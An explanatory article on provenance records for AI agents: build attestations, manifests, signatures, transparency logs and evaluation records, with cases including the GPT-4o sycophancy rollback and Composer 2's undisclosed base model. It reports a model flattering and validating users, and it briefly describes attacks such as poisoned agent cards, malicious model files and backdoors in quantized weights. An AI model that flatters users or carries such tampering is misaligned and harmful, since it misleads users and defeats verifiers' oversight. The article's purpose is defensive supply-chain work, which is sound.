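# Provenance checks linking build, deployment and evaluation records for AI agents

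## The three kinds of record and how each is tied to one exact agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages and moving money. Three kinds of record describe an agent. A *build record* covers what went into the agent and which process assembled it. An *evaluation record* covers which version the testers examined, how, and with what results. A *deployment record* covers which version ran, where and when. A provenance check compares the three to find out whether they describe the same agent, but a match does not show that the agent is safe. The *verifier*, who does the checking, may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, and usually has to rely on tests that someone else ran earlier on a system the verifier never saw.

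OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, shows how the link between a test and the system tested can break. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out a new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged their impulsive plans. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before every conversation) to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had covered at least three different systems: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a revised prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two people using ChatGPT at the same moment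 could have reached different ones.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because its staff expected the change to be subtle, and it later conceded that the release notes contained too little information. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024, all under the same name.

Suppose a researcher had measured GPT-4o's behaviour on April 20. Somebody who read the result on April 26 and then opened ChatGPT would have been using a different model from the one measured, and nothing on the screen showed this. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the episode to make the point that the earlier findings were not necessarily wrong, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they still applied. They presumably applied again after the rollback, but the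 model's name didn't show that either.

OpenAI knew exactly which version it was shipping and had test results for it, but misjudged its behaviour. The offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI launched even though a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Better records would have helped people outside the company, who did not know which version was running, but they would not have helped OpenAI.

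Regulators have faced the outsiders' problem too. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May 2026 that it was still unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had then deployed to fix the problem.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls this sort of change a *silent update*, which it defines as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience, without public disclosure that ties the change to a named version and a date. An unannounced tweak to a safety filter counts even if the model itself is unchanged, while a retraining with a new version number and a changelog entry does not, however large it is.

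### What an agent consists of

In that one week OpenAI changed two different things, the trained model and the prompt in front of it. An agent has more parts than that. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, divides an agent into the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and a *scaffold*, meaning all the fixed text and code around the model: the system prompt, the code that turns the model's output into tool calls, the code that extracts a final answer. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, work with a list of six parts:

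- the model and its tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes
- the system prompt
- the tool descriptions and the router that picks among tools
- the retrieval policy and the document collection that the agent searches
- the software libraries that the agent depends on
- the postprocessor, which edits the model's output before anyone receives it

Neither list includes memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) does, and it also points out that a tool's output typically goes back into the model's working text with no mark of how far to trust it. The output therefore shapes the agent's next decision.

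Ristea and Mavroudis define a configuration as including any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. This covers misuse classifiers, safety filters, inference settings such as the degree of randomness, the serving software and the hardware. The whole set is usually called the *agent configuration*. It must also include the agent's permissions, because an agent allowed to spend €200 differs from one allowed to spend €20,000, even if they are otherwise identical.

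Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to this bundle into layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, such as through further training or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. System-layer changes affect prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access and routing. Surface-layer changes are differences between the chatbot and the programming interface, or a switch of model mid-session. They object that governance frameworks mostly apply to the model layer, while many changes happen at the system layer. This seems right, and it matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's effect on the world depends so much on its tools and permissions.

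The three records are made at different times, often by different organisations. A developer's build system writes the build record. A testing team, perhaps at another company, writes the evaluation record. Whoever operates the agent writes the deployment record. Each organisation names things in its own way, and a name like "the expenses bot, October release" may be clear in one office but not elsewhere. The records form a chain only if they share identifiers that give the same result whichever party looks them up.

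The deployment record poses its own difficulty because it must cover a process as well as a design. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) strictly separates the intended configuration from any one run of it. The intended configuration consists of items (agents, prompts, tools, models, policies), each with revisions that nobody may alter afterwards. A run is one execution of that design under particular conditions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds that the same configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, and that the credentials companies now issue to such processes authenticate the container but not its content. A valid credential therefore establishes that the process is trusted, but not which weights and prompt it contains.

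### Identifiers, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis offer a small formal framework for describing a good shared identifier, and it lets us state the GPT-4o problem precisely.

A *resolution*, *r*, maps each identifier *i* (such as a name, version string or web address) to the configuration it refers to, or to nothing if it refers to none. For example, when a user picks "GPT-4o" from a menu, the resolution is the routing of the request by OpenAI's servers to a particular model under a particular prompt.

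A *context*, *C*, is a period of time, a region, a population of users, or some combination of these. The resolution is *stable* for an identifier over a context if every observation within the context leads to the same configuration. Stability therefore depends on the identifier, the resolution and the context. For example, "GPT-4o" may well have been stable over one afternoon in mid-April 2025, but it was not stable over the whole of April.

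Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, has identifiers that range from fixed to moving. A commit's identifier is stable by construction, because Git derives it from a hash of the commit's content, so it cannot later refer to something else. A tag, such as "release-2.1", is stable only by convention, since people are supposed to leave tags alone but can move or delete them. A branch name is meant to move so that it points at the latest work. This makes it useful to a colleague who wants the newest code but unsuitable for an audit report.

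A safety claim is *bound* if its identifier leads to the configuration that the testers examined and is stable over the context in which people will rely on the claim. Otherwise it is *unbound*. An unbound claim may be true of that configuration, but a later party can't reliably use the identifier to find it.

This splits every claim of the form "system *i* has property *P*" into two assertions:

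1. Some configuration went through an evaluation and showed *P*.
2. The system that people now reach through *i* is that configuration.

A claim about an agent can be false, or it can stop being bound to one exact agent, and either failure can occur without the other. A sloppy test of a precisely identified agent gives a false claim that is still bound to that agent. A careful test of "GPT-4o" in mid-April 2025 gave a claim that was probably true but was no longer bound to one exact agent two weeks later. From outside, the two failures look alike. If a second team repeats a test and gets a different answer, the first team may have been wrong, the second team may have measured differently, or the system may have changed under the same name. Without a stable identifier, nobody can tell which happened. An auditor that certified a system in March has the same problem in June. It cannot tell from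 the name alone whether the certificate still covers what is running, so it must either audit again on a fixed schedule or treat every use as potentially uncertified, and both options are expensive.

Ristea and Mavroudis call stability a necessary condition for substantive claims. Their own account of unbound claims implies that a claim can be true without it, but stability is roughly necessary for a claim to be useful to anyone who was not present.

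The definitions do not settle how to treat minor changes, such as a patch to the serving software or a batch of servers with newer chips. They require a stable identifier to lead always to the *same* configuration, but count it as failing only when it leads to *materially different* ones. Under the strict reading, where any change breaks stability, a large hosted service would seldom count as stable for long. The relaxed reading requires somebody to judge which changes are material, using evidence about behaviour that an identifier does not supply. The tools below support the strict reading, since they can detect that something changed but not whether the change matters.

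### Digests, signatures, attestations, logs and trusted hardware

A *digest* is a short fingerprint of a file. A program runs the file's exact bytes through a hash function, most often SHA-256, which returns a number usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing any byte gives a different one. These functions are designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same digest, or to work back from the digest to the file. A company can therefore publish the digest of a confidential prompt today and show the prompt to an auditor next year, and the auditor can confirm that it is the same text.

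A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. But a bare signature on a file is a poor record because it doesn't show what the signer meant by it. It might mean "we built this", "we tested this" or "this is fit for release", so the signer and verifier have to agree on the meaning beforehand.

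An *attestation* fixes that by stating the meaning explicitly. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a widely used framework for securing the software supply chain, defines it as an authenticated statement about a software artifact. The statement has a subject (which artifact) and a predicate (what is being asserted about it), so the signature only has to show who made the statement. In the format that SLSA recommends, in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the subject is a list of artifacts, each with a name and a digest. A claim that "the expenses agent passed its tests" is only as precise as the name "expenses agent", but the digest identifies the exact object the claim is about. The claim may still be false, in which case the signature shows who is responsible for it.

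A dishonest signer can still show different signed statements to different people, or withdraw a statement and deny that it existed. A *transparency log* is a public list that only grows, in which others can detect a deletion or an alteration. The method comes from the certificates that secure websites. The log's operator hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one digest stands for the entire list, a structure known as a Merkle tree. The operator can then produce a short proof that a given entry is in the list. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), published by the IETF, the body behind most internet standards, also describes a short proof that today's list still contains everything in an earlier one. If the operator has issued a signed receipt for an entry and later cannot prove that the entry is there, that is evidence of misconduct. *An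 Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published in June 2026, sets out a general architecture for logging signed statements about any kind of supply chain. A log does not check whether statements are true, and it keeps false ones as long as true ones.

Besides checking files and statements, a verifier wants to know what a remote computer is actually running. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) can help with this. It is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, describes the arrangement as an environment that runs the code and a *remote attestation* mechanism that lets a distant user verify the environment's integrity and state. In outline, the hardware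 takes a digest of the software as it loads and signs that digest with a key held by the chip, and the user compares the result with the digest they expected. SLSA warns readers not to confuse remote attestation with a software attestation, which is a statement signed by a person or a build system. Otsuka and colleagues stress that a TEE will run whatever code it receives. If the operator loads harmful code, the TEE will run it and provide a valid proof that it is the code the operator loaded.

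### How a manifest is made

A digest covers one file, but an agent is many files plus some settings. A single identifier for the whole agent comes from a *manifest*, which lists the parts of one agent configuration with a version or digest for each.

To create an identifier for an agent's entire configuration, the developer first lists the parts and computes a digest for each part that is available as bytes. The developer then writes the list in a *canonical form*, which follows fixed rules for how the text must look. Finally, the developer hashes that text to produce the identifier.

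The middle step, canonical encoding, is essential because two programs can write the same content as different bytes, which would produce different digests. For example, one program may write the prompt entry before the tools entry and another may write it after, or only one may indent with spaces. Canonical encoding, as used in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), gives the same bytes for the same content regardless of field order or spacing. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a proposal for structured evaluation records, writes the record as JSON (a common text format for structured data), converts it to the canonical form defined by the internet standard RFC 8785, and takes the SHA-256 digest. The digest also changes with the version of the format and with any change in the conversion software's output, so anyone re-deriving it needs the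 same version of the software. The record's header therefore includes the software version.

Canonical form standardizes only the layout of the list, so two prompts that have the same meaning but different wording still count as different prompts.

Su and colleagues hash each of their six parts separately. In their worked example, from an experiment in which they tampered with an agent's system prompt, five of the six entries match between the declared manifest and the observed one. The prompt's digest begins with c23ca1 in the declared manifest and f957c9 in the observed one. A single digest over everything would have shown only that something was different, while separate digests show that the difference is in the prompt.

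They also tested what such a check misses, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 120 test items per condition. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs. Adding an instruction to the chat template, the formatting that wraps messages before they reach the model, changed 77.5% of them. The manifest listed neither the temperature nor the chat template, and the check passed every time. They then made a harmless wording change to the system prompt and installed a minor software library update. None of the agent's decisions changed, but the check failed every time. Other models and repeat runs gave the same pattern.

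The missed changes are more serious than the false alarms, because a match is only as reliable as the list of parts it is based on. Su and colleagues therefore want evaluation reports to publish that list, and they suggest adding a digest of the chat template to the model's entry. The false alarms don't worry them, because a tool for detecting change should flag changes, and a human can look into them. That is reasonable, but a team that edits its prompts every week will get a harmless alarm every week and stop reading the alarms.

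*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter scheme, in which an agent's definition gets a digest when its owner registers it. Every revised prompt or added tool requires a new registration, which creates a new digest and retires the old version.

### What stays fixed and what may change

Some facts about an agent should be able to change without making it a different agent. For example, its owner may mark a version as withdrawn after finding a dangerous flaw, or a new test result may come in. If the manifest contained these facts, each change would alter the digest and break the link to every earlier record.

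*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a prototype registry for sharing agents, similar to the public libraries from which programmers download code packages. When somebody publishes an agent, the registry validates its manifest, puts the manifest into canonical form and stores it permanently under its own digest. Search indexes, summaries of evidence and the agent's current status are kept outside the manifest so they can change freely. A user who downloads a manifest can recompute the digest and compare it with the registry's. Publishers sign the digest rather than a web page, whose content might change.

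Test results go in separate *evidence records*. Each record identifies one agent version and one manifest digest, and contains the method, the inputs (configuration, random seeds, environment), the outputs with their own digests and, optionally, attestations. A separate append-only log tracks each version's status, such as active, deprecated, retired or revoked, with a time and a reason for each status. The registry must not return a retired or revoked version when someone looks up the agent by name.

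The split is sensible and worth copying, with two reservations. The design's required manifest fields include the agent's lifecycle state, although the rest of the design keeps that kind of information out of the manifest. Taken literally, this means that revoking an agent would change its digest. The experiment that Pautsch and colleagues report, with eight agents and 24 queries, concerns search. They still planned to test how verification performs under attack or heavy use.

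### An expense agent, and the parts that resist hashing

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to pay employees' expenses. When an employee submits a receipt, the agent checks it against the company's rules and either sends the payment or passes the claim to a manager. The agent's starting configuration has four parts.

| Part | Entry in the manifest | What the company can hash |
|---|---|---|
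| Model | A dated snapshot of a model that an outside provider hosts | The snapshot's name only |
| System prompt | Version 7 | The full text |
| Tool list | Version 3: read a receipt, look up an employee, send a payment | The tools' descriptions and permissions, but not the bank's software behind the payment tool |
| Policy | Version 2: pay up to €200 without a manager's approval | The full text |

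A real manifest would have more rows, for the surrounding code, the filters and settings such as temperature. The company puts the list into canonical form and hashes it to get a digest. The build system writes the digest into the build record, the testers copy it into their report, and the operations team logs it whenever the agent starts. If the testers found that the agent refuses to pay the same receipt twice, the digest identifies the exact agent they tested.

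How reliably an address identifies a component depends on what was hashed, as listed in the right-hand column. The company holds the text of the prompt and the policy, so their digests identify them exactly. If it ran an open model on its own servers, it could also hash the weight files directly. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and the company can hash only the model's name. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish a family identifier, such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one unchanging version. An *alias* is a name whose model the provider may change at will. The expense agent uses a snapshot, which is the right choice, but the company relies on the provider's promise, not the digest, that the model won't change. If the provider altered the weights and kept the name, the company's manifest would still hash to the same value.

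Remote tools raise the same difficulty. The sample manifest in AgentHub is for a code review agent and lists the web addresses where that agent answers requests. A hash of the manifest identifies the exact addresses but not the software running there. In the expense agent's case, the bank could change how its payment service handles a duplicate request without any change to tool list version 3. To solve this, the tool's operator has to publish its own versions or attestations.

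Memory is hard to identify with a digest because it is meant to change. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for agents that persist over time, describes a deployed agent as a versioned body plus an editable memory, both running on a model and a host that can be swapped. The body (its actions, policies and procedures) can have a digest. The memory holds revisable experience, so a digest of it would be out of date after the next conversation. Suppose the expense agent has noted that the sales director's taxi receipts never need itemising. It will now treat some claims differently from the agent the testers saw, even though all four entries in the manifest are unchanged. The company can hash the memory at set moments, such as the start of each test and each morning in service, or it can wipe the memory before every run. The benchmark's experiments give each run a fresh state,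 which keeps the comparisons clean but leaves the long-running agent unexamined.

Live web content is even harder to verify because there is nothing to hash in advance. If the agent looks up the day's exchange rate or checks a price on a hotel's website, the page affects its decision but did not exist in that form during testing. Su and colleagues give a fixed document collection a snapshot number. For the open web, the best the company can do is log a digest of each page after the agent fetches it. That helps an investigator later, but a verifier cannot use it beforehand.

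A manifest therefore mixes well-supported entries with weaker ones, and it should mark which are which. Su and colleagues propose that each entry note whether it came from the operator's own declaration, signed build records, or an attestation of the running system. For the expense agent, the company would mark the prompt and policy digests as its own declarations until it has a signed build record to back them. It would also have to note that the model's name came from the provider and that nobody at the company has seen the weights.

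## How the build record is made and checked

The expense agent's manifest marked its prompt and policy digests as the company's own declarations. A build record can provide evidence for such a declaration if the record comes from a process that the prompt's author cannot edit. Most software companies already have such a process in their *build platform*, a service such as GitHub Actions that fetches source code, builds it into a finished package, and can sign a statement about what it did.

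### What a build attestation contains

A build attestation commonly has three layers. The outermost is an envelope that carries the signature. The middle layer is an in-toto statement, which ties a claim to an artifact's digest. The innermost layer is the claim itself, commonly in SLSA's *provenance* format, which describes how a build platform produced that artifact. Suppose the company packs the expense agent's code, prompt, policy and tool list into a container image, a single package that any server can run. Inside the envelope, the record would then have these parts:

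| Field | Content for the expense agent | What a verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Digest of the finished container image | Compares it with the digest of the image in hand |
| Builder | Identifier of the build platform | Checks that it trusts this platform and that the right key signed |
| Build type | The template for this kind of build | Uses it to interpret the other fields |
| External parameters | What the company asked for: a repository address and the branch "main" | Checks every value and rejects unfamiliar ones |
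| Internal parameters | The platform's own settings | Usually nothing, because it already trusts the platform |
| Resolved dependencies | The exact commit behind "main", plus other files that the build fetched | Traces each one back to its own record, if it has one |
| Run details | An identifier for the run, with start and finish times | Finds the right logs after an incident |

in-toto matches artifacts purely by digest. The artifact's name is optional, and a record with the right name and the wrong digest is a record of something else. Where a record gives several digests for one file, made with different hash functions, a match on any one of them is enough. The company and its verifiers therefore need to agree on which functions they accept, since one old, weak function in the list could let a forged file through.

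The company asks for a build of the branch "main", which may point to a different commit tomorrow. The platform looks up the commit that the branch points to at that moment and writes its hash into the record's resolved dependencies. Since the prompt and the policy are files in the repository, the hash also identifies their exact text.

SLSA recommends keeping settings in files next to the source code, so that a verifier who has checked the commit has also checked the settings. This advice suits agents because their temperature, spending limits and tool permissions could easily be kept in such files. If someone instead changes the prompt through an administration page after the build, the record is still accurate about the build but no longer describes the agent.

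For the hosted model, the signed record is no better than the unsigned manifest, because it too contains only the snapshot's name.

The builder field represents everything that must be trusted for the record to be correct, including the hardware and the people who run the service. SLSA requires verifiers to accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, so that someone who steals one platform's key can't forge records for the others. For example, GitHub may sign records for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build.

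### What each build level adds

SLSA grades builds from level 0, which has no requirements, to level 3. SLSA's *Build* specification defines the steps in between.

At level 1, the platform automatically generates a record of who built the package, by what process and from what main input. The record may be incomplete and unsigned, and it is trivial to forge. It still helps prevent honest mistakes, such as releasing a package built from a commit that never reached the official repository.

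At Level 2, a hosted platform must generate and sign the record, and the recipient must check that it is authentic. Someone who alters the package afterwards can no longer change the record to match. Interfering with the build itself may still be easy.

At level 3, the platform must stop one build from influencing another and must keep its signing keys out of reach of the steps that users write. A build often runs code from outside packages, and at level 2 a malicious package might get the key and sign whatever its author wanted. To do the same at level 3, the attacker would need a vulnerability that most adversaries couldn't exploit.

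All of this concerns the path from source to package. A level 3 record for the expense agent would show which commit its payment limit came from, but not who approved that commit. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of the specification, which adds a Source Track to cover this. Tracks for the build environment and dependencies were still in development.

Under SLSA's Source Track, the system that hosts the code issues an attestation for a single revision, stating its repository and the source level it meets. The two-party review rule requires two trusted people, one of whom may be the author, to approve the final version of a change before it enters a protected branch. An attestation that this review took place would show the expense agent's auditor that no employee acting alone had raised the payment limit from €200 to €20,000. However, an organisation may exempt a "trusted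 robot", such as a bot that updates software libraries, so the auditor should also ask which robots are exempt.

### A signed agent card

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies build records to the *agent card*, a document that describes an agent to other agents. Red Hat's engineers work on Rossoctl, an open-source program that manages agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers. Rossoctl already verified the identity of each running agent. But before Rossoctl reads a card, a developer writes it, a build pipeline packages it, and a registry or configuration store holds it. An attacker with access to the store could swap in a card that redirects traffic or contains poisoned tool definitions. The identity check would still pass because the running program is genuine.

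To close this gap, Red Hat signs cards through Sigstore, an open-source set of signing services:

1. The build workflow on GitHub Actions proves its identity with a token from GitHub.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that workflow. The certificate is valid for minutes.
3. The workflow signs the card and adds the repository, the commit and the workflow that produced it.
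4. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, stores the signature, the certificate and the provenance.
5. The workflow discards the private key, and the certificate expires.

Companies that sign with a permanent key have to guard it for years, because anyone who steals it can sign anything. Here the key is discarded after signing, so it can't be stolen later. The log entry shows when the signing happened, so a verifier can still rely on the signature long after the certificate has expired.

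Rossoctl acts as the operator, the program that decides whether an agent may go into service, and makes five checks when it meets a signed card:

1. It parses the signature bundle and loads Sigstore's root certificates.
2. It verifies the signature against the Fulcio certificate.
3. It compares the signer's identity with the repository and workflow it expected.
4. It confirms that Rekor logged the signing.
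5. It extracts the repository and commit from the provenance.

The most important check compares the signer with the expected workflow. A stranger can obtain a valid Sigstore signature for a card, and no other check on the list distinguishes that card from the company's. Extracting the commit is hardly a check, since it only supplies information for a person or a policy to use. Rossoctl also accepts unsigned cards, even when it enforces signatures on the rest.

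The build-time signature shows that a particular workflow produced the card from a particular commit, but not that the program now answering requests matches the card. Rossoctl establishes that match with SPIRE, a system that gives each running program a cryptographic identity inside the cluster. SPIRE does not verify who built the card, so Rossoctl needs both checks to catch an impostor program presenting a genuine card or a genuine program presenting a doctored one.

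The signature covers the card, but not the container image, the prompt or the model unless the card contains their digests. Red Hat's statement that "the trust picture is complete" when both checks pass is therefore too generous. Red Hat plans to have SPIRE refuse an identity to any program that runs from an unsigned image, but support for this is experimental. The workflow itself also signs the card, which seems to fall short of build level 3, where user-written steps cannot access the signing secrets. Red Hat acknowledges that neither check establishes whether an agent has the skills its card lists.

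### Training and release claims

A model's weights need a longer record than a card does, because nobody can tell what went into the weights by reading them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose twelve claims for such a record in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*.

Six of the claims are *training claims*, which describe how the developer trained the model. They cover the datasets and how the developer sampled them, the training scripts and commits, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate and random seeds, the type of chip and its drivers, and the run itself, including its times and the digests of its logs and output. The record contains only hashes of some details, such as the hardware, so a verifier learns almost nothing about them until the developer reveals the values.

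The other six are *release claims*, about how a recipient can safely use the model:

- its name, version and digest
- the file format
- any custom code in the package
- the results of malware scans
- a few basic tests
- the permissions it needs, such as network access

The file format matters because some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code as soon as somebody loads the file. An attacker could use a malicious model file to take over a computer before the model produces any output.

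Tan and colleagues sign their claims through Sigstore and tie them to the model's digest, so nobody can reuse a claim for a different model. They have not yet tested the scheme, but they plan to try it against compromised software packages, malicious files from a public model library and models with hidden backdoors. They will count the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A system that flagged every step would score perfectly on this measure, so they also plan to count false alarms on clean files. They concede that static checks cannot reliably find a subtle backdoor. A full list of training data identifies what the model learned from, but harmful data can pass screening.

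### Atlas, or letting the training computer write the record

Signed training claims still depend on the developer's word. Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), reduces that dependence by having the computer that does the training write the record.

Atlas's threat model has three untrusted parties, which might collude. A cloud provider might poison the training data, a hub that distributes models might attach another model's signature, and a producer might misdescribe a model's components. Atlas assumes that the transparency log's operators, the verifiers and the users can be trusted, and that the hardware works correctly. It excludes physical attacks on the machines, even though the untrusted cloud provider houses them.

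A program running alongside the training pipeline hashes every file that enters or leaves the pipeline. The pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and at the end of each step the program signs a record of the step with a key that the TEE generated. Each record contains the hash of the records for the step's inputs, so a verifier can trace the finished model back towards the original data. The log stores these records alongside known-good digests. A verifier first checks the signatures and digests, then the hardware's evidence about how the step ran, and finally the model's lineage, as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

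Spoczynski and colleagues tested this on two fine-tuning jobs, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular task. One used BERT, an older language model, and the other a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The training overhead stayed under 8%, mostly from generating the manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel processing cut it by up to half.

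These figures are preliminary and come from small models. The reranker versions were based on models of roughly two billion parameters and ran on ordinary Intel server processors. The largest models train on graphics chips, where Spoczynski and colleagues say hardware attestation is still difficult to support. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence about the overhead for a frontier model.

The case studies did not include attacks either. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that Atlas can expose an undeclared dependency because it logs every operation in the pipeline. This seems right for anything that enters an attested pipeline. But a producer could prepare a dataset elsewhere and introduce it as original work. The chain of records would then start when the dataset entered the pipeline, and there would be no earlier records to check.

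### Model signing and AI bills of materials

*Model signing* is much simpler. A publisher hashes the weight files and signs the result, so anyone who downloads them can check that they came from that publisher unaltered. The Open Source Security Foundation runs a project for this. Spoczynski and colleagues regard it as a crucial building block, but say other tools are needed to trace what a model came from.

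A signature also stops applying when somebody converts the model, for example by quantizing it, even if the conversion was honest. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a security vendor's proposal for an internet standard, would have whoever runs the conversion tool sign a record containing the digests of the original and converted models and the numerical error in each layer. An unusually large error in one layer might be a sign of tampering. Sharif cites research in which attackers inserted malicious weights into quantized models with an 88.7% success rate, and the altered models passed standard security checks. For very large models, the proposal hashes each layer separately and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.

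An *AI bill of materials* lists a system's components in a standard format such as CycloneDX or SPDX. It resembles the manifest but may also cover training data and the people responsible. Sharif objects that these formats document a model's lineage without proving it. Tan and colleagues address this by bundling their CycloneDX 1.6 list with signatures and scan reports.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX 1.5 for secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data. The extended bill of materials adds the source datasets, their access conditions, the run's settings, and digests of the model file, the container and the results. Automated programs fill it in before, during and after the analysis. During the run, they intercept libraries and models as the analysis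 loads them, which catches components that inspecting the files beforehand could miss.

Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% reproducibility, 96.2% precision in matching components to known vulnerabilities, and 63% less manual oversight. They got these results in a simulated facility, with a model that predicts cancer outcomes.

None of these numbers measures completeness. A list can be perfectly reproducible and still omit the same library every time. High precision means that nearly all the reported vulnerabilities were correct matches, not that the system found every vulnerability. Measuring completeness requires comparing the list with an independent inventory of what the system contained. Such a comparison may reveal omissions or errors. Radanliev and colleagues cite research in which different tools produced different lists from the same software, so at least one of those lists must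 have been incomplete or incorrect.

### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026), a developer then found evidence that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor had not mentioned Kimi at the launch. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed for an explanation.

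In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks AI's platform under an authorised commercial partnership. The problem was that Cursor's customers did not know it was using Kimi.

Even after the admission, reports differed on how much the base model had contributed. According to eWeek, Cursor's Lee Robinson attributed about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model to the base model. In The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the quarter refers to pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. A public training record could have resolved the difference.

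*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1.04-trillion-parameter model that Cursor made by further training an existing general-purpose model. That training changed the weights and therefore the digest, so a digest of Composer 2 itself would not have exposed the connection to Kimi. If Cursor had listed the digest of the starting weights among its resolved dependencies, anyone could have compared it with the digest of Kimi's public weights.

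But Cursor would have supplied the information for that record. Even at level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, so a valid, signed record could have left Kimi out. SLSA states that its controls cannot directly stop a producer who intends harm, and that customers need some other basis for trust, such as a large community that reads the source code. There is no sign that Cursor intended harm, but the signature would have been valid whether the omission was innocent or malicious.

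Atlas suggests that the training platform is a better source for the build record than the developer. If Fireworks had hashed the weights as they entered its training platform, the record would have included the hash of Kimi's weights, whatever Cursor declared. Cursor's customers would have benefited only if they or an auditor could see that record.

A company that built an agent on Composer 2 that week was less able than Cursor to record the model's origin. It could honestly have entered "Composer 2" in its build record, but it had no weights to hash and could not have learned from the name that the model was based on Kimi. A builder can trace a model only as far as the first supplier that does not disclose its inputs. The builder can ask that supplier for a signed statement, and should mark the model's origin as unknown if it doesn't get one.

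In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is "hard to track". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Cursor's owner, Anysphere, is one of three companies the committees focused on. The committees put one set of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Knowing which base model an agent runs on is useful even to readers who do not share the committees' view of Chinese models.

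### Tools that the agent chooses while running

Even when every supplier is candid, a build record also omits tools that the agent finds after the build, because SLSA's resolved dependencies are the files that a build needs. Suppose the company lets the expense agent search an online directory for a currency converter. The build record can include the directory's address and the agent's instructions for choosing a converter, but not which one the agent will pick.

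Radanliev and colleagues want bills of materials to record the calls a program makes while running, including an agent's decisions. Their method can detect a library that loads inside the container. But if the converter is remote, the company can log only the request and the answer.

The company could instead ship the agent with a fixed list of permitted tools and a signed card for each. This would make the agent's choice of tools predictable, but the company would need a new build whenever the list changed, and the software behind each tool could still change, as with the bank's payment service. If the agent has to choose freely, the company can find out which tools it used only from logs of the running system.

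## What an evaluation record has to contain

An evaluation record describes an event whose result depends on the test as well as the agent, whereas a build record describes a package that stays the same after the build.

Suppose a testing team checks whether the expense agent ever pays the same receipt twice. A useful record would contain these entries:

| Entry | Content for the expense agent | Why a later reader needs it |
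|---|---|---|
| Agent | Manifest digest, covering the model snapshot, prompt, tools, policy and surrounding code | To compare the tested agent with the one in service |
| Safeguards | Duplicate-payment filter on | The same agent may fail more often with the filter off |
| Test set | Version 4, with a digest: 200 pairs of matching receipts | Another version may be easier |
| Grader | Version 2 of a script that reads the simulated bank's ledger | Another grader may score the same behaviour differently |
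| Attempts | 5 for each pair, 1,000 in all | A single attempt can miss a rare failure |
| Failures | 3 duplicate payments, each on a different pair; 20 crashed runs, which the testers repeated | The treatment of crashes affects the score |
| Environment | Simulated bank, no internet access | The result may not carry over to other conditions |

The manifest digest links this record to the build record. As in AgentHub, the entries about the test stay outside the manifest. The testers can sign the whole record as an attestation whose subject is the agent's digest.

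### A test of the model is not a test of the agent

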